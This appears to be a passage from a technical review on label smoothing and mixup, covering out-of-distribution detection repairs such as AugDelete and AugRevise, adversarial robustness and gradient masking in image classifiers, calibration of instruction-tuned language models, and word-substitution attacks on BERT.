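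On the torchvision ResNet-50 with the new recipe, AugDelete raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 72.8% to 83.1%, about the same as with the old recipe. The AUROC of ASH rose from 53.5% to 81.7%. Accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.3%. AugDelete needed about 20% to 30% of the training images for its full benefit, and 10% helped a lot.

AugDelete only partly restores detection performance. FPR95 for the maximum logit fell from 85% to 63%, but it was 53% with the old recipe. NNGuide, which depends on features as well as logits, recovered to 77.5%, nine points below its old result. KNN's result stayed the same, because AugDelete does not change the features.

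An engineer who can train a network from scratch can avoid more of the damage, for example by using RegMixup, which keeps the ordinary loss alongside the mixup loss and so still rewards high logits on unblended images. Among the 56 public networks, the one trained with RegMixup had an AUROC less than a point below the baseline, while the mixup network was five points below. But RegMixup raised accuracy by only half a point, compared with 1.4 points for mixup.

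AugRevise, also by Xiong and colleagues, keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and adds a loss to RegMixup that separates original images from blends. They noticed that the largest logits of evenly blended images are hard to tell apart from those of unfamiliar images, so training can use blends in place of collected unfamiliar images.

If $m$ is the larger share in a blend, the new loss compares the energies of the original image $x$ and the blend $\tilde{x}$:

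$$P = \frac{e^{S_{\text{energy}}(\tilde{x})}}{e^{S_{\text{energy}}(x)} + e^{S_{\text{energy}}(\tilde{x})}}, \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{m}{1+m}\ln P - \frac{1}{1+m}\ln(1-P)$$

This loss is lowest when $P = m/(1+m)$, that is, when the original image's energy exceeds the blend's by $\ln(1/m)$. The target gap is 0.69 for an even blend but only 0.11 for a 90/10 blend, which still looks much like the original. The formula fixes a difference in energy, although Xiong and colleagues describe the loss as fixing the ratio of the largest logits. After training, AugRevise also applies AugDelete to the last layer.

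The table compares the repairs on the 200-class task, using the maximum-logit score.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 86.4% | 87.0% | 46.9% |
| Old recipe with mixup | 86.9% | 84.0% | 57.8% |
| Old recipe with RegMixup | 87.6% | 87.0% | 48.0% |
| Old recipe with AugRevise's version of mixup | 87.3% | 87.7% | 42.1% |
| New recipe | 86.7% | 82.8% | 62.5% |
| New recipe with AugDelete | 86.7% | 85.6% | 51.9% |
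| Full AugRevise | 87.7% | 87.9% | 41.7% |
| Full AugRevise with label smoothing | 87.3% | 87.2% | 43.9% |

RegMixup kept mixup's accuracy benefit with almost no loss in detection performance. AugRevise improved on the old recipe in all three columns, although its lead in AUROC is under a point. Putting label smoothing back into AugRevise made every result slightly worse, including accuracy.

The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where AugRevise raised AUROC from 80.4% to 83.7% and accuracy from 77.3% to 82.1%. On the full ImageNet task, it raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 83.0% to 84.8% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. The new torchvision network after AugDelete was more accurate, at 80.3%, but had a worse FPR95, at 63% against 49% for AugRevise. The accuracies are not directly comparable, because the new torchvision recipe trains for longer than the 100 passes used for AugRevise.

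Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy and detection but not ECE. Retraining the last layer with one-hot labels also removes the soft targets that limited the network's confidence, so an engineer who uses AugDelete should recheck calibration afterwards.

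## Label smoothing and mixup under adversarial attack

An adversarial example is an image altered by someone who searched for a change that makes the network fail. Networks trained on clean images with label smoothing or mixup often do better against the one-step attack FGSM, and around 2019 some researchers hoped that these methods could replace adversarial training, which takes much more computation. Attacks with more steps and more starting points remove nearly all of this benefit. Adding moderate label smoothing to adversarial training improves accuracy under strong attacks, but only by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

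Except where the text mentions transfer, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Researchers call this a white-box attack.

### Logit gaps and gradient gaps

The case for smoothing as a defence starts from a linear approximation, which Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, work out. A small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ changes each logit $z_k$ by about $\delta^\top \nabla_x z_k$. The answer flips from the correct class $y$ to a wrong class $j$ when

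$$z_y + \delta^\top \nabla_x z_y < z_j + \delta^\top \nabla_x z_j.$$

If no pixel may change by more than $b$, the most damaging choice is $\delta = -b\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j)$. It closes the gap between the two logits by $b$ times the sum of the absolute gradient differences over all pixels. The attack therefore needs a budget of at least

$$b = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}.$$

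The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator is the gradient gap. With a logit gap of 6 and a gradient gap of 300, the attacker needs $b = 0.02$, or about 5 out of 255. Halving every logit halves both gaps and leaves $b$ unchanged. Label smoothing shrinks the logit gap, so it can help only if it shrinks the gradient gap by a larger proportion.

The approximation works well for small budgets but can be far off for larger ones. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 8 out of 255, it predicted that 55% of images would survive a one-step attack, and about 56% did. On handwritten digits, where the usual budget is 0.3 of the full pixel range, it predicted that 57% would survive, but 95% did.

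Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both gaps, but the gradient gap much more. They wondered whether shrinking the logit gap directly would have the same effect. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, show how smoothing does this by rewriting its loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty. With the definition of ε used here, the smoothed loss is

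$$-\log p_y + \varepsilon\left(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\right).$$

For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the correct logit is 1.67 above the average of the three, so label smoothing with ε = 0.1 adds 0.167 to the loss of 0.170.

Goibert and Dohmatob attribute label smoothing's benefit to a smaller gradient gap. But their version of the budget formula replaces the logit gap with 1, so it leaves out the fact that smoothing shrinks the logit gap too. When Shafahi and colleagues measured both gaps on digits, the smaller logit gap completely offset the gain from the smaller gradient gap, and smoothing alone made the network slightly less robust.

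Goibert and Dohmatob obtained more favourable results. They tested label smoothing on digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN against four attacks and reported better accuracy than with plain training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.05 rose from 25% at a smoothing strength of 0.005 to 39% at 0.4. With a budget of 0.2, it stayed between 10% and 12%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. They also tried giving the whole smoothed share to the class with the lowest predicted probability, which raised the 39% to 43%.

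The results for the Carlini and Wagner attack, the strongest one tested, are less convincing because it ran for too few iterations on this ResNet and one of the SVHN networks. According to a footnote, more iterations would have broken the models.

Shafahi and colleagues got much larger gains by adding random Gaussian noise to the training images. These are their results for handwritten digits under a 40-step PGD attack:

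| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | about 3% |
| Label smoothing and the same noise | 71% |
| Adversarial training | 93% |

On CIFAR-10, whether the combination of label smoothing and noise beat adversarial training depended on the attack's loss function. Under a 20-step attack that raises the cross-entropy loss, a network with ε = 0.95 and noise kept 53.9% accuracy, against 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When the attack targeted the difference between logits instead, the smoothed network kept 40.7% and the adversarially trained one 46.9%.

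### Why mixup resists small changes

Zhang and colleagues reported a similar contrast between weak and stronger attacks in the original mixup paper. They attacked two ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, one trained plainly and the other with mixup, changing each pixel by at most 4.

| Attack | Plain, still correct | Mixup, still correct |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Iterated FGSM, ten steps | 0.1% | 0.4% |

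Their statement that mixup made the network 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM comes from the first row. They acknowledged that neither network withstood the iterated attack. Under that attack, the true class was among the network's top five answers slightly less often with mixup (4.2%) than without it (6.6%).

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, offer a theoretical explanation for the one-step result. They first rewrite mixup so that the labels are one-hot. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so a blend labelled "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog" has the same expected loss as one labelled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Seen this way, mixup trains on one-hot labels with images that have moved towards another random image. The average share of the distance is

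$$s = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + 1},$$

which is one-third at α = 1.

If the data are centred so that the average image is zero, mixing an image with a randomly chosen one shrinks it on average. In a linear classifier, or a ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking a correctly classified image weakens the evidence for its class. An attacker also weakens this evidence, but by moving the image along the gradient, which is the most efficient direction. How well mixup prepares the network for the attack depends on the angle between the gradient and the direction in which mixup moves the image.

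Take two classes, with a single logit $f(x)$, a predicted probability $p$ and a label $y$ of 0 or 1. To first order, mixup adds

$$s\,|p - y|\;\lVert\nabla f\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(\nabla f, x)|$$

to the loss on the image, while an attack of length $\eta$ adds $\eta\,|p-y|\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert$. The two are equal when $\eta = s\,\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(\nabla f, x)|$. The theorem adds the second-order terms and proves that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under an attack of this length. A low mixup loss therefore implies a low loss under small attacks.

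The theorem assumes two classes, a logistic loss, a linear or fully connected ReLU network, and correct predictions on all the training examples. It compares second-order approximations of both losses, so it gives little information about large changes to an image.

The attack budget it covers can be very small. In a test with 100 artificial ten-dimensional examples, the smallest cosine between the gradient and the input after training was 0.061. At α = 1, this covers changes of about 2% of the typical size of an input value. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 dimensions, and a random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.002 or 0.003 with the image, which would reduce the budget to about a thousandth of the typical pixel value. Trained gradients are not random, so the true figure may be higher.

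The bound on the loss is loose as well. With two equally common classes and α = 1, the average loss is 0.25 even when the model fits the mixed labels perfectly. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so a model with an average loss of 0.25 under attack could still misclassify up to 36% of the training images. The 2020 paper claims protection only against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leaves iterated attacks to future work.

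### How gradient masking hides a weakness

A network's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on its true robustness, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Gradient masking can make this limit far too high. If the loss around an image is nearly flat, or full of small peaks, the gradient is little help in finding nearby images that the network misclassifies.

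More random starting points help with the small peaks. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, an attack with a single start will almost always fail, but an attack with 10,000 starts will almost always succeed.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* to test two defences related to label smoothing. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing penalises differences in logits between pairs of ordinary training images. Both defences train on images with added Gaussian noise. Mosbach and colleagues first ran PGD with its default settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally with many random starts (10,000 on digits and 100 on CIFAR-10).

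| Accuracy under attack | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | Many starts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Digits, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

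On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared more robust than adversarial training under the default attack but less robust under the strongest attack. All the CIFAR-10 figures are low because the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the two defences had produced many local peaks.

Shafahi and colleagues looked for masking in their own logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy under attack fell from 52.3% to 49.9% with nine random restarts and to 40.9% with 1,000 steps. They considered these drops small, and the loss around eight test images looked smooth to them. They conceded that the network was less robust than an adversarially trained one under such strong attacks.

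There are also reasons to doubt their other results. On digits, one of their squeezed networks had similar noise and scored 72% under a default 40-step attack, close to the 70.6% that Mosbach and colleagues later cut to 5%. Their appendix lists a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.9 and noise that kept 34% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 2% under FGSM with the same budget. A 20-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack. If the entry is correct, FGSM found adversarial examples that PGD missed, and the network's true robustness is at most 2%.

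Mosbach and colleagues did not test label smoothing, so their results count against it only by analogy. The digit experiments provide more direct evidence, since smoothing without noise left 0% accuracy under ordinary PGD. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also cites two studies in which networks trained on clean data with smoothing failed against attacks with more steps or attacks adapted to the defence.

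Mixup can make a network easier to attack. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) compared mixup at α = 1 with ordinary image changes, such as flips and crops, and with artificial images from a generative network. The experiments used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting, and varied the share of training images that each method altered, from none to all. Mixup lowered the error on clean images but raised it under all four PGD attacks. The other two methods gave much lower error under attack than mixup.

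The differences between methods shrank as the attacks became stronger, because every network then misclassified most images. The study also sampled 1,000 random points at a fixed distance from each test image and counted how often the predicted class changed. It changed more often for networks trained with a lot of mixup than for the others, which suggests that their decision boundaries lay closer to the test images. This test doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't distort it.

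These results are consistent with the ImageNet experiment, where mixup helped against FGSM but did almost nothing against a ten-step attack. They conflict with the mixup theorem if it is read as a general result, but the theorem covers only a small neighbourhood of the training images in a two-class task. A ten-class network can easily have test images whose nearest decision boundary lies outside that neighbourhood but within the attacker's budget.

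The most common strong test today is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and an attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Weaker attacks already reduce the accuracy of networks trained on clean images to nearly zero, with 0% for label smoothing on digits and 0.4% for mixup on ImageNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher at the same perturbation budgets.

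### Moderate smoothing inside adversarial training

Label smoothing plays a different role in adversarial training, where the training images already contain attacks and smoothing only has to adapt the labels to them. Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They changed one setting at a time in a standard PGD training recipe and measured accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack, and under RayS, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels.

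| ε | ResNet-18, clean | AutoAttack | RayS | Wide ResNet, clean | AutoAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 86.1% | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 82.7% | 48.8% | 53.7% | 86.0% | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | 82.7% | 49.2% | 53.7% | 86.1% | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| 0.3 | 82.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% | 86.0% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| 0.4 | 82.4% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 86.2% | 52.7% | 60.6% |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 0.7 points for the ResNet-18 and 0.8 for the Wide ResNet, with almost no change on clean images. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because accuracy also mostly improved under RayS, an attack that uses no gradients. Pang and colleagues still advise careful testing whenever a defence includes smoothing.

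They suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating the network's confidence. This is plausible because an adversarially trained network gets only about half of attacked images right, yet training with one-hot labels pushes it towards full confidence on all of them.

Pang and colleagues also warn that excessive smoothing harms robustness. In their results, raising ε from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 points, though it remained slightly higher than without smoothing. They cite another study, which used a smoothing strength of 0.5, as stronger evidence of harm.

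Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) report in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that a smoothing strength of 0.5 can lower robustness when training uses multi-step attacks. Their example is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under their strongest attack fell from 52.8% to 51.9%. But the smoothed network did better by 0.3 to 0.9 points in all five other comparisons in their tables, which cover PGD training on three datasets and TRADES on the other two. Heavy smoothing therefore seems to make little difference when the training attack is strong.

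Other settings matter much more than label smoothing. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved the Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%, which is about seven times the best gain from smoothing. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, so anyone tuning weight decay on clean images would hardly notice the difference. If a smoothed network is compared with an unsmoothed one from another paper, a difference in robustness could easily come from weight decay instead of smoothing.

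Label smoothing also helped in two faster forms of adversarial training, where ε = 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 and 0.3 points. But it did not reliably add to the gains from other improvements. In a larger Wide ResNet that already used a smoother activation function instead of ReLU, ε = 0.1 added 0.02 points and ε = 0.2 subtracted 0.25.

### Overfitting and hard examples

Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit late in training, when accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Rice and colleagues studied this in 2020 and recommended stopping training when accuracy under PGD peaks on held-out images. Pang and colleagues note that, according to later benchmarks, early stopping alone matched almost all the improvements to PGD training proposed until then. They made early stopping part of their standard recipe, so the gains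 from smoothing above are in addition to its benefits.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace part of this overfitting to training images that are hard to learn. Their theory uses a two-class linear classifier, where hard examples are those close to the decision boundary. An example's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to $1 - \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $m$ is the example's distance from the boundary on the correct side.

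Suppose an attack can reduce this distance by 1. The pull then rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example at distance 1, and from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy example at distance 5. Adversarial training therefore shifts the emphasis towards hard examples, and a larger attack budget shifts it further.

Lee and colleagues then compared the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images, ranked by how often a network misclassified them during training. They lowered the learning rate after 100 passes over the data. The network then began to classify the attacked hard images correctly, but its accuracy on attacked test images dropped quickly. Its accuracy on the easy training images did not change. In standard training, lowering the learning rate at the same point reduced test accuracy very little.

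This timing suggests that the network was memorising the labels of hard images without learning anything useful for new ones. Removing hard images partway through training tests this more directly. It improved test accuracy in both kinds of training, and more so in adversarial training.

Choosing how many images to remove is difficult, so Lee and colleagues keep them all and smooth each label in proportion to its image's difficulty, a method they call difficulty proportional label smoothing. Easy images keep nearly one-hot labels, and hard images get softer targets that the network can match without memorising a fully confident answer. They report that the method improved robustness with several datasets and training algorithms.

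The approach resembles the calibration method of Qin and colleagues, which sets the smoothing strength for each image according to how easily an attack changes the model's prediction. It also avoids a weakness of ordinary smoothing, which gives easy and hard images the same target. But an image may be hard because its label is wrong, because it is ambiguous, or because it shows a rare but important case, and the softer label weakens the training signal from all three.

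### Masking in single-step adversarial training

Smoothing is riskier when the training attack has only one step. Vivek and Babu showed that a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to make FGSM ineffective while remaining vulnerable to stronger attacks. Naseer and colleagues built a training method, Mask-AT, to show how smoothing can keep PGD from revealing this vulnerability as well.

Mask-AT adds large random noise to each training image, takes one FGSM step, and moves the result back within the budget of 8 out of 255. The network then trains on this image with a smoothed label. At the strongest setting, the correct class has a target of 0.25 and each of the nine wrong classes has 0.083.

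Without smoothing, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. When Naseer and colleagues increased only the smoothing, accuracy rose to about 75%, far above what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

To test whether the robustness was real, they designed an attack that borrows gradient information from a second network without gradient masking. At each step, the attack changes the image so that the target network's logits move away from its logits for the clean image and towards those of the second network. It also rescales the target network's logits before computing the loss, so that their small size no longer weakens the gradient. The table compares 100 steps of PGD with 50 steps of this guided attack on Wide ResNets, all trained with heavy label smoothing. Adversarial mixup, by another group, trains on blends of clean and attacked images.

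| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | PGD | Guided | CIFAR-100, PGD | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | 86.2% | 46.8% | 44.7% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Adversarial mixup | 93.2% | 70.4% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| Mask-AT | 93.4% | 72.9% | 29.7% | 39.5% | 1.6% |

Multi-step adversarial training with heavy smoothing lost about two points, so the smoothing caused little masking. On CIFAR-10, adversarial mixup lost about a third of its apparent robustness and Mask-AT lost more than half. Both lost nearly all of it on CIFAR-100.

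On CIFAR-10, adversarial mixup still looks slightly better than multi-step training, and its clean accuracy is much higher. But its accuracy under the guided attack fell from 57.5% at 10 steps to 51.5% at 20 and 46.4% at 50, and a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. The accuracy of multi-step training fell much less, from 46.6% to 45.2% and 44.7%.

Mask-AT provides strong evidence that smoothing can cause masking, since smoothing was the only setting that changed between 0% and 75%. The evidence about adversarial mixup is weaker because that method also changes the training images. Naseer and colleagues also argue formally that smoothed labels produce smaller gradients, but their argument concerns the gradients that update the weights during training. An attacker computes gradients with respect to the image and can use a one-hot label, so the evidence linking smoothing to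 masking comes mainly from the experiments.

Some common checks would have missed the problem. One is whether attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one step, and another is whether attacks that use the model's weights succeed more often than attacks that don't. Naseer and colleagues note that adversarial mixup and feature scattering, another defence with heavy smoothing, generally pass both.

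Changing the attack's loss function reveals more. On CIFAR-100, feature scattering kept 44.8% accuracy under the version of PGD in AutoAttack that raises the cross-entropy, but 3.0% under the version that uses a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the logits. An engineer who runs only standard PGD would see the higher figure and miss the drop that the full AutoAttack shows.

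### Attacks that transfer from another network

An attacker without access to the target network's weights can create adversarial examples on a different network and try them on the target. How both networks were trained can affect how well such attacks transfer.

Mixup gave some protection in the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples on a separate plain ResNet-101 and tested them on two other networks, one plain and one trained with mixup. With FGSM, the plain network misclassified 57.0% of the examples and the mixup network 46.0%. With the ten-step attack, the error rates were 57.3% and 40.9%. The mixup network therefore classified 59% of the ten-step examples correctly, but it got almost none right when the same attack used its own gradients. The protection depends on the attacker having neither access to the weights nor a good way to imitate them.

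Shafahi and colleagues provide some evidence on label smoothing from experiments on digits, where most of the robustness came from adding Gaussian noise. Under a transferred PGD attack, a network with smoothing alone kept 29% accuracy, one with noise alone kept about 81%, and one with both kept 85%.

On CIFAR-10, they report 71.6% accuracy under a transferred attack for a network with label smoothing and noise, and 63.4% for adversarial training. The comparison is rough because they took the second figure from Mądry and colleagues, who used their own attacks. Part of the difference also comes from accuracy on clean images, which was 92.9% for the smoothed network and 87.3% for the adversarially trained one.

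Heavy smoothing can also mask the gradients of the attacker's network, which makes that network a poor source of adversarial examples. For this reason, Naseer and colleagues guide their attack with a network that has plain or multi-step adversarial training. A low transfer rate from one smoothed network to another may therefore reflect a bad choice of source. Testing the target with examples from several networks, including plain ones, gives a better estimate of what an outside attacker could do.

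## Label smoothing and dropout in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A translation model may have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma2-2B has about 256,000. An answer usually consists of many tokens, so a model's calibration on single tokens can differ from its calibration on whole answers.

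### Tokens and whole answers

With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the correct token has a target of about 0.9 and each wrong token gets ε/K, or about 0.000003. The loss is lowest when the correct token's logit is about 12.6 above the others, compared with 9.1 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Because smoothing spreads ε evenly, a synonym of the correct word gets the same target as a fragment from another alphabet. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared uniform smoothing with soft targets that depend on the model and the context. On a tool-use task, uniform smoothing with ε between 0.03 and 0.20 raised accuracy by at most about three points and sometimes lowered it, while the context-dependent targets gave the best result.

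The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, work out the effect for translation. Let $q(y_t)$ be the true probability of token $t$ given the text before it. A model that fits the smoothed labels perfectly gives the token a probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)\,q(y_t)$, so an answer of $T$ tokens gets

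$$\ln p(y) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t) + T\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

At ε = 0.1, the last term subtracts 0.105 for every token. Even if a sentence has only one possible translation and the model has learned it, a 20-token translation gets a probability of only 12%. An empty translation needs just the end-of-text token, whose probability is never below ε/K. Every full translation of 121 or more tokens is less probable than the empty one, so an exact search for the most probable output would return the empty translation.

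Real systems use less thorough methods such as beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of promising partial translations at each step. Smoothing improved translation quality for three of four language pairs when beam search kept four partial translations, but when it kept 200, smoothing lowered quality for two pairs and made almost no difference for the others.

Liang and colleagues also added up the probabilities of the 200 outputs and compared the total with how often the human reference translation was among them.

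| | Total probability, plain | Total probability, smoothed | Reference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 9.7% | 3.1% | 13.6% |
| English–French | 9.8% | 2.5% | 9.4–9.5% |

The smoothed models were badly underconfident. Müller and colleagues had found that smoothing improved calibration in translation, but they measured single tokens. The two results are compatible because small errors in confidence compound over a sequence. Suppose each token is right 92% of the time, independently of the others, and the model's confidence in each is 90%. The gap is only two points per token, but over 20 tokens the true chance of getting everything right is 19%, while the model's estimate is 12%.

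The bias can be partly reversed after training. Liang and colleagues subtract a small constant from every token's probability, set negative results to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. Subtracting ε/K, the theoretically recommended amount, raised both totals in the table to 6.7%. Subtracting ten times as much raised them to 9.6% and 9.4%, about the same as without smoothing.

Many calibration tests avoid long answers by using multiple-choice questions. Researchers score each listed answer with the model and rescale the scores so they sum to one. A low ECE on such a test is only weak evidence that the probabilities the model gives to free-form text are well calibrated.

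### What instruction tuning does to calibration

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text (pretraining), then trains on requests paired with good responses (instruction tuning). Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made several open models overconfident. They tuned three models on three datasets, with and without label smoothing at ε = 0.1. The table gives ECE on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, first without smoothing and then with it.

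| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4% → 9.4% | 9.6% → 2.8% | 7.1% → 1.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11.3% → 7.3% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 3.8% → 1.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3% → 12.5% | 34.1% → 2.0% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

ECE also fell in every comparison on two other question sets, and accuracy never changed by much more than a point. (One of those comparisons is doubtful, because the published HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca tuning are identical in every figure, which looks like a copying error.)

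Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on translated exam questions. These are the average ECEs over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, with OpenHermes as the tuning data:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned | Tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
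| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

Label smoothing brought calibration back to roughly its level before tuning. It even helped in Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data and where tuning without smoothing had raised confidence but not accuracy.

The results were less consistent on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages. Instruction tuning without smoothing lowered Mistral's average ECE from 15.0% to about 13%, so tuning does not always harm calibration. Smoothing still lowered ECE for every model, but for LLaMA tuned on OpenHermes the drop was only from 15.9% to 15.3%.

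Smoothing also did less for small models with large vocabularies. In the 2025 experiments, the benefit was clear for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, smaller for the 3-billion one and smaller still for the 1-billion one. Huang and colleagues trace this to a limit on how confident such models can get. The logits come from multiplying a hidden vector of $D$ numbers by the last layer's weights. If the entries of that vector and the weights are bounded, the length $R$ of the whole list of logits can grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$. With $V$ tokens, no token's probability can then exceed about

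$$\frac{1}{1 + V e^{-R}}.$$

For $R = 15$, this ceiling is 0.99 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 0.93 with 256,000. Halving $D$ would reduce $R$ to 10.6 and lower the ceiling for 256,000 tokens to 0.14. Label smoothing penalizes overconfidence, so it does not help a model that this ceiling prevents from becoming overconfident.

The argument is plausible, but the bound depends on the size of the weights, which training can change. Gemma2-2B also seems to contradict the argument. It has the largest vocabulary and a small hidden vector, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a function in Gemma 2 that limits the size of its logits. Smaller logits normally mean lower confidence, however, so it is hard to see why the function would contribute to overconfidence.

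Memory is a practical obstacle to label smoothing. Efficient versions of the ordinary loss store only the correct token's logit, but the smoothed loss also needs the sum of all the logits. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma's vocabulary, a standard implementation of the smoothed loss used 28,000 MB. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation that needs about 1,200 MB.

The main results of the two studies do not compare smoothed models with temperature-scaled plain models. In most image tests, smoothing lost its advantage in that comparison. Whether it would also do so for instruction-tuned models is unknown.

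### Rejecting errors in text tasks

Label smoothing harms error rejection in image classifiers, but this harm is less clear in text. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model often used for classification. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same thing. They measured the average risk over all levels of coverage.

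Label smoothing lowered average risk for four of five training sets when the test data came from the same source as the training data, and for four of five when it came from other sources. On datasets built to mislead models, it raised average risk for four of five. Most of these changes were below two points. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes lowered average risk on same-source data for all six training sets tested, but raised it on the misleading datasets for five.

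Average risk reflects accuracy as well as ranking, and it can hide poor performance at low coverage, where smoothed image networks did worst. Xia and colleagues did find worse rejection in a smoothed film-review classifier. The evidence on text is therefore mixed, and an engineer would have to check performance at strict thresholds separately.

### Word-level attacks

An attacker cannot change words by tiny amounts, as with pixels, so text attacks usually replace them. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) tests three such attacks on BERT and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. TextFooler swaps important words for synonyms, and BAE generates replacements with another language model. Both use only the classifier's outputs, while SemAttack also uses its gradients.

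The table shows how often each attack changed a correct answer from BERT, first without label smoothing and then with heavy smoothing (ε = 0.45).

| Task | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.4% → 88.9% | 57.1% → 53.4% | 86.4% → 54.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 88.3% → 77.5% | 74.8% → 62.8% | 52.7% → 30.5% |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 99.3% → 92.9% | 55.4% → 45.1% | 93.6% → 36.2% |
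| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 96.5% → 96.2% | 75.0% → 74.8% | 99.1% → 91.9% |

Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed. Milder smoothing at ε = 0.1 gave nearly the same protection on news topics but less on film reviews. In a few cases, smoothing made attacks more successful. For ALBERT, a third model, it raised BAE's success rate on film reviews from 60% to 65%.

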